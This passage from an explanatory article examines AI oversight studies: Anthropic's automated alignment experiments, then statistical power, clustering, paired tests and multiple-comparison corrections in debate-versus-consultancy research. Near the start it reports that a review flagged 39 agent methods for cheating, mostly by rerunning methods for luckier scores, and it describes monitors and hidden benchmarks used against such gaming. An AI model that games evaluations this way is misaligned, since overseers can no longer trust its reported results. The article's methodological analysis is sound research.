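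The August study's main experiments also had no weak teacher. Agents could build training data in many ways, as long as they didn't copy a stronger model's behavior. The fraction of the gap closed therefore measures how well the agents fixed a behavior, not how well a model learned from weak supervision.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, so it penalizes uneven results. If a method closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.63 but the geometric mean is 0.43. A method that makes no improvement on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall.

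Chen, Wen and Kirchner made the score harder to game than in April. The agents submitted trained models and never saw the test examples, a monitor checked their code before each run, and the researchers kept one benchmark for each behavior out of the search. The top method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark for all ten behaviors. A later review flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly for rerunning the same method in hopes of a luckier score. None of the 39 was among the methods the researchers reported.

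The score doesn't include side effects. A separate check covered those, and a method failed it only if a model's general abilities fell by a statistically significant amount. The reported method lowered results on an instruction-following test for all ten behaviors, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. All ten still passed because, with 200 test prompts, the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

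Comparisons with people again depend on the baseline. For deception, Anthropic compares the 85% of the gap closed by the agents' best methods with the 20% closed, on average, by six people's proposals. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal at roughly 60% to 70%. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

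In another experiment, which comes closer to weak-to-strong supervision, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. The trained model was scored by an automated audit that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, while the released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, had closed 72%. A PGR uses the best available training as its ceiling, so if we used the released model instead of a perfect score, the 65% would become about 90%.

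## Statistical power: how large a difference the studies can detect

In Anthropic's August study, the check for side effects allowed drops of up to 12 points because 200 test prompts were too few to detect them reliably. Small studies comparing oversight protocols can likewise miss a real difference or find one that is due to chance.

Researchers usually address the second risk with a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two protocols were equally accurate. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if p is below 0.05. Statistical power, which addresses the first risk, is the probability that a study will find a significant difference if a true difference of a given size exists. Researchers often aim for 80% power, which means a study would miss a true difference of that size one time in five.

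### How many judgments a comparison needs

If two protocols have true accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent judgments needed for each protocol is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power. The part in square brackets measures how much single judgments vary by chance, which is greatest when accuracy is near 50%. The table applies the formula to 88% and three lower figures, the first of which is 78%. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges were 88% accurate with debate and 78% accurate with consultancy.

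| Accuracies compared | Judgments needed per protocol |
|---|---|
| 88% and 78% | 218 |
| 88% and 83% | 775 |
| 88% and 86% | 4,435 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many judgments. Studying the details of a protocol therefore takes many judgments, because those details tend to have small effects. For example, Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with double consultancy, in which the two sides don't answer each other. Judge accuracy was almost the same on easier questions (82.5% and 82.2%) but differed on harder ones (65.7% and 62.0%). The study used 433 test questions in total, while detecting a 3.7-point difference at these accuracies takes about 2,640 independent judgments per protocol. Showing that the difference is larger on hard questions than on easy ones, which would make sense if replies matter most when questions are hard, takes about 5,100 judgments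 per protocol at each level of difficulty.

The formula also gives the smallest difference a study can reliably detect, which is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions per task. If two protocols are each about 80% accurate and we treat their results as independent, the standard error is 5 points, so the smallest detectable difference is 14 points. They therefore pooled tasks of the same type before testing for significance. The three reading tasks provide 384 questions, enough to detect a difference of about 8 points, and the five closed tasks provide 640, enough to detect about 6. The image task was the only one of its type and could not be pooled, so its smallest detectable difference remained 14 points.

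Low power also makes significant results misleading. Suppose debate's true advantage is 3 points and the standard error is 2.2 points, roughly what 640 questions would give. The measured advantage then has to reach 4.4 points to be significant, which will happen about 27% of the time. Any significant advantage the study finds for debate will therefore overstate the true one by at least 1.4 points, or almost half.

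### Judgments that share a question or a judge

So far we have assumed that judgments are independent. But a misleading question can fool most judges, and a careless judge makes mistakes on many questions. Five judgments of one question therefore contain less information than five judgments of different questions.

The design effect measures this loss:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

*m* is the number of judgments per question, and *r* is the correlation between judgments of the same question. If *r* is 0, knowing whether one judge was right doesn't help predict whether another was, and if *r* is 1, the judges of a question all get it right or all get it wrong. Dividing the total number of judgments by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent judgments that would be equally informative.

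Suppose 5 people judge each of 40 questions, and *r* is 0.2. The design effect is 1.8, so the 200 judgments are equivalent to about 111 independent ones. With 20 judges per question, the design effect rises to 4.8, and the 800 judgments are equivalent to about 167 independent ones. Quadrupling the number of judgments increases the effective sample size by only half. With only 40 questions, the effective sample size could not exceed 200, however many people judged each one.

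The loss can be substantial. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured it on tests of language models whose questions come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the grouping roughly tripled the standard error of a model's score, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%.

QuALITY also has several questions about each story. Khan and colleagues used only one question per story in their human experiments, mainly so that judges wouldn't learn about a story from an earlier question. They allowed up to five per story for model judges.

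### Comparing protocols on the same questions

Researchers can recover some of the lost power by testing both protocols on the same questions. A hard question then lowers both scores, and much of its effect cancels out when we subtract one from the other. In this invented example, a model judges 400 questions under two protocols:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 304 | 36 |
| A wrong | 16 | 44 |

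Protocol A is 85% accurate and protocol B is 80% accurate. If we ignore that both protocols answered the same questions, the standard error of the difference is 2.7 points and p is about 0.06. Only the 52 questions that one protocol got right and the other got wrong are evidence of which is better, and A was right on 36 of them. A paired test takes this into account, lowering the standard error to 1.8 points and p to about 0.005.

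If the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of ρ, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the variance. (Miller gives a reduction of one third in a worked example with this correlation, but his own formula gives one half.) For 128 questions and accuracies near 80%, the smallest detectable difference changes as follows:

| Correlation between protocols | Smallest detectable difference |
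|---|---|
| 0 (or pairing ignored) | 14.0 points |
| 0.3 | 11.7 points |
| 0.5 | 9.9 points |
| 0.7 | 7.7 points |

Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance, since it requires no extra data, and recommends reporting the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation. He also suggests having a model answer each question several times, which reduces the variance from randomness in its answers but not from the choice of questions. In his example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number could cut it by more than two thirds.

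Human studies have to assign different judges to each protocol, but the questions can still be the same. If *m* people judge each question under each protocol, the design effect for the difference between protocols becomes

1 + (*m* − 1)*r* − *mc*

where *c* is the correlation between judgments of the same question under different protocols. With one judgment per question, this reduces to 1 − *c*, the same saving as before. With more, the result depends on whether the same questions are hard under both protocols. If they are, *c* is close to *r* and the design helps. If each protocol has its own hard questions, *c* is close to zero and the full loss from clustering remains.

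### Debate against consultancy with human judges

Khan and colleagues designed their final human experiment to produce statistically significant results. It had 47 questions, 21 judges and four protocols: debate and consultancy, each in a static version (a finished transcript) and an interactive one. Each judge saw a question only once, and the researchers rotated the protocols so that every question appeared under all four. They generated a new transcript each time, so judges who saw the same question under the same protocol read different arguments.

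The 953 judgments come to about 238 per protocol, or five per question under each protocol. If the judgments were independent, this sample size would give 83% power to distinguish 88% from 78%. Debate beat consultancy with p = 0.001 in the static versions and p = 0.048 in the interactive ones. Neither the main text nor the appendices on the human experiments name the test or mention a correction for clustering.

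If the test treated the judgments as independent, we can estimate how much a correction would matter. The table uses five judgments per question and an assumed *r* of 0.2:

| Correlation across protocols (*c*) | Design effect | p, static | p, interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0002 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 1.8 | 0.014 | 0.14 |

The static result is significant in every row and would remain so unless the design effect reached 2.8. The interactive result stops being significant once the design effect exceeds about 1.02. Even without any correction, if debate's true advantage were exactly the size observed, a repeat of the same experiment would find a significant difference only about half the time.

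*c* may be well below *r*, because accuracy varied more between questions under consultancy than under debate. The extra variation came mostly from sessions in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer. The judges also differed more from each other under consultancy. Each judge made about 11 judgments per protocol, so these differences create a second kind of clustering, which the table leaves out. Researchers can handle both kinds with a regression model that includes separate terms for questions and judges.

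The earlier experiments support debate more strongly than the interactive p-value does. Before the final test, Khan and colleagues collected 2,362 judgments in seven smaller experiments on other questions. Six of these experiments included both protocols, and debate was more accurate than consultancy in all six. They weren't exact replications, since the researchers kept changing the models, prompts and length limits. The researchers also didn't control for the greater length of debate transcripts until the sixth experiment, so debate might have had an advantage in the earlier ones.

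The unaided baseline of 60% is less precise than you would expect from 480 judgments, because they covered only 24 questions, with about 20 judgments each. People who haven't seen any arguments probably guess on similar grounds, such as which answer sounds more plausible, so their answers to a question are likely to be correlated. If *r* is 0.2, the design effect is 4.8 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. Debate's 28-point gain over this baseline is still clearly real. But the debates used different questions, so we can't pair the results by question to estimate the gain more precisely. If we also allow for clustering in the debate results, the gain could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 39 points.

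### What the early null results rule out

When a study finds no significant difference, the confidence interval shows which differences it rules out. Two early papers by Parrish and colleagues found that arguments did not help people who already had passages from the story. Neither paper gives an interval for this comparison, but we can estimate one from their data.

In the two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues used a repeated-measures analysis, which compares each judge's results across conditions. The degrees of freedom they report imply that 13 of the 16 judges entered the analysis. Leaving out abstentions and averaging over both turns and both payment schemes, judges were right about 81.9% of the time without the arguments and 80.2% with them. The precision of this 1.7-point difference depends on how much the effect of the arguments varied from judge to judge:

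| Standard deviation between judges | 95% interval for the effect of arguments |
|---|---|
| 5 points | −4.7 to +1.3 points |
| 10 points | −7.7 to +4.3 points |
| 15 points | −10.8 to +7.4 points |

The experiment therefore probably rules out a 10-point benefit from the arguments, but it doesn't rule out a benefit of 3 or 4 points unless the judges were very consistent.

The one-turn experiment was much larger. Parrish and colleagues released data on 1,472 questions, with three judgments per question in each condition, or about 4,400 judgments per condition. They report accuracy separately for three groups of questions, which differ in how the wrong answer was chosen. Adding arguments to the passages lowered accuracy in these groups by 1.6, 2.8 and 4.6 points. About half of the questions were in the group with the smallest drop. If the rest were split evenly between the other two groups,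 the overall drop was about 2.7 points.

If the 4,400 judgments per condition were independent, the standard error would be about 1 point. They weren't, because the questions came from only 112 stories and some workers were consistently better than others. But even if clustering doubled the standard error, the interval would run from about −6.4 to +1.1 points. This experiment is therefore much stronger evidence than the two-turn experiment. It rules out all but a very small benefit from one-turn arguments and suggests they may have done slight harm.

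### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

Researchers who want to show that two protocols are about equally accurate need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest difference in either direction that they would consider unimportant. They then run two tests, one for whether the true difference is above the lower end of the margin and one for whether it is below the upper end. They can do both at once by checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error on one side.

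Suppose two protocols each score 80% on 128 questions, and the researchers choose an equivalence margin of 5 points. Without pairing, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +8 points, which is too wide to establish equivalence. The researchers would need about 1,100 independent judgments per protocol to have 80% power to show equivalence when the protocols are equally accurate.

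Khan and colleagues found identical accuracy whether or not people could question the debaters. With about 238 judgments for each version, the 90% confidence interval for the difference extends about 4.9 points either side of zero. If the judgments were independent, this result would just pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. With a design effect of 1.3, the interval would widen to 5.6 points either side and the result would fail the test. A large benefit from interaction is therefore unlikely, but the data don't rule out a benefit of a few points, which could still be worth having if questioning the debaters takes little effort.

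Kenton and colleagues concluded that changes such as the number of turns "seem to have little effect", but they did not set a threshold for "little". On the image task, they found no significant difference between debate and direct answering (p = 0.11), but with only 128 questions, they could easily have missed a 10-point difference.

A significant result with one judge and a non-significant result with another are not evidence that the judges differ. On the closed tasks, Kenton and colleagues compared debate with direct answering and found p = 0.037 when GPT-3.5 was the judge and p = 0.1 when Gemini Pro 1.0 was. If both differences favored debate and had independent errors of similar size, a test of whether debate helped one judge more than the other would give a p-value of about 0.75, so the results are compatible with debate helping both judges equally.

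### Many comparisons at once

A test at the 5% level will find a significant difference in 5% of comparisons where none exists, so a study with many comparisons will probably produce some false findings. Kenton and colleagues tested four judges on the reading tasks with four methods (debate, consultancy, and direct answering with and without the text). Four methods form six pairs, so the four judges give 24 comparisons. The closed tasks add 12, with four judges and three methods, and the image task adds three, with one judge and three methods. If all the methods were equally accurate, about two of these 39 comparisons would be expected to be significant by chance. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 86%. Testing the nine tasks separately instead of pooling them would give 135 comparisons and almost seven expected false findings.

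The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. Debate and direct answering can be compared in nine combinations of judge and task type, so each p-value would have to be below about 0.006. The GPT-3.5 result, at 0.037, is too high. It would still fail if we counted only the two judges that Kenton and colleagues consider most informative, which would raise the threshold to 0.025. Their cautious conclusion that debate helped little or not at all on these tasks fits the corrected result better.

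The choice of correction can also determine whether a result counts as significant. Khan and colleagues' interactive result has a p-value of 0.048, which fails the Bonferroni threshold of 0.025 for two comparisons. Holm's method also limits the chance of any false finding to 5%, but it tests the smallest p-value first and relaxes the threshold after each result that passes. The static result passes at 0.025, so the threshold for the interactive result rises to 0.05, and it passes too. Researchers therefore need to choose the correction and the set of comparisons before they see the results.

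Several comparisons can also strengthen a finding when they all agree. Debate beat assigned consultancy on all nine of Kenton and colleagues' tasks. If the two protocols were equally accurate and chance decided which one scored higher on each task, debate would have a 1 in 512 chance of leading on all nine.
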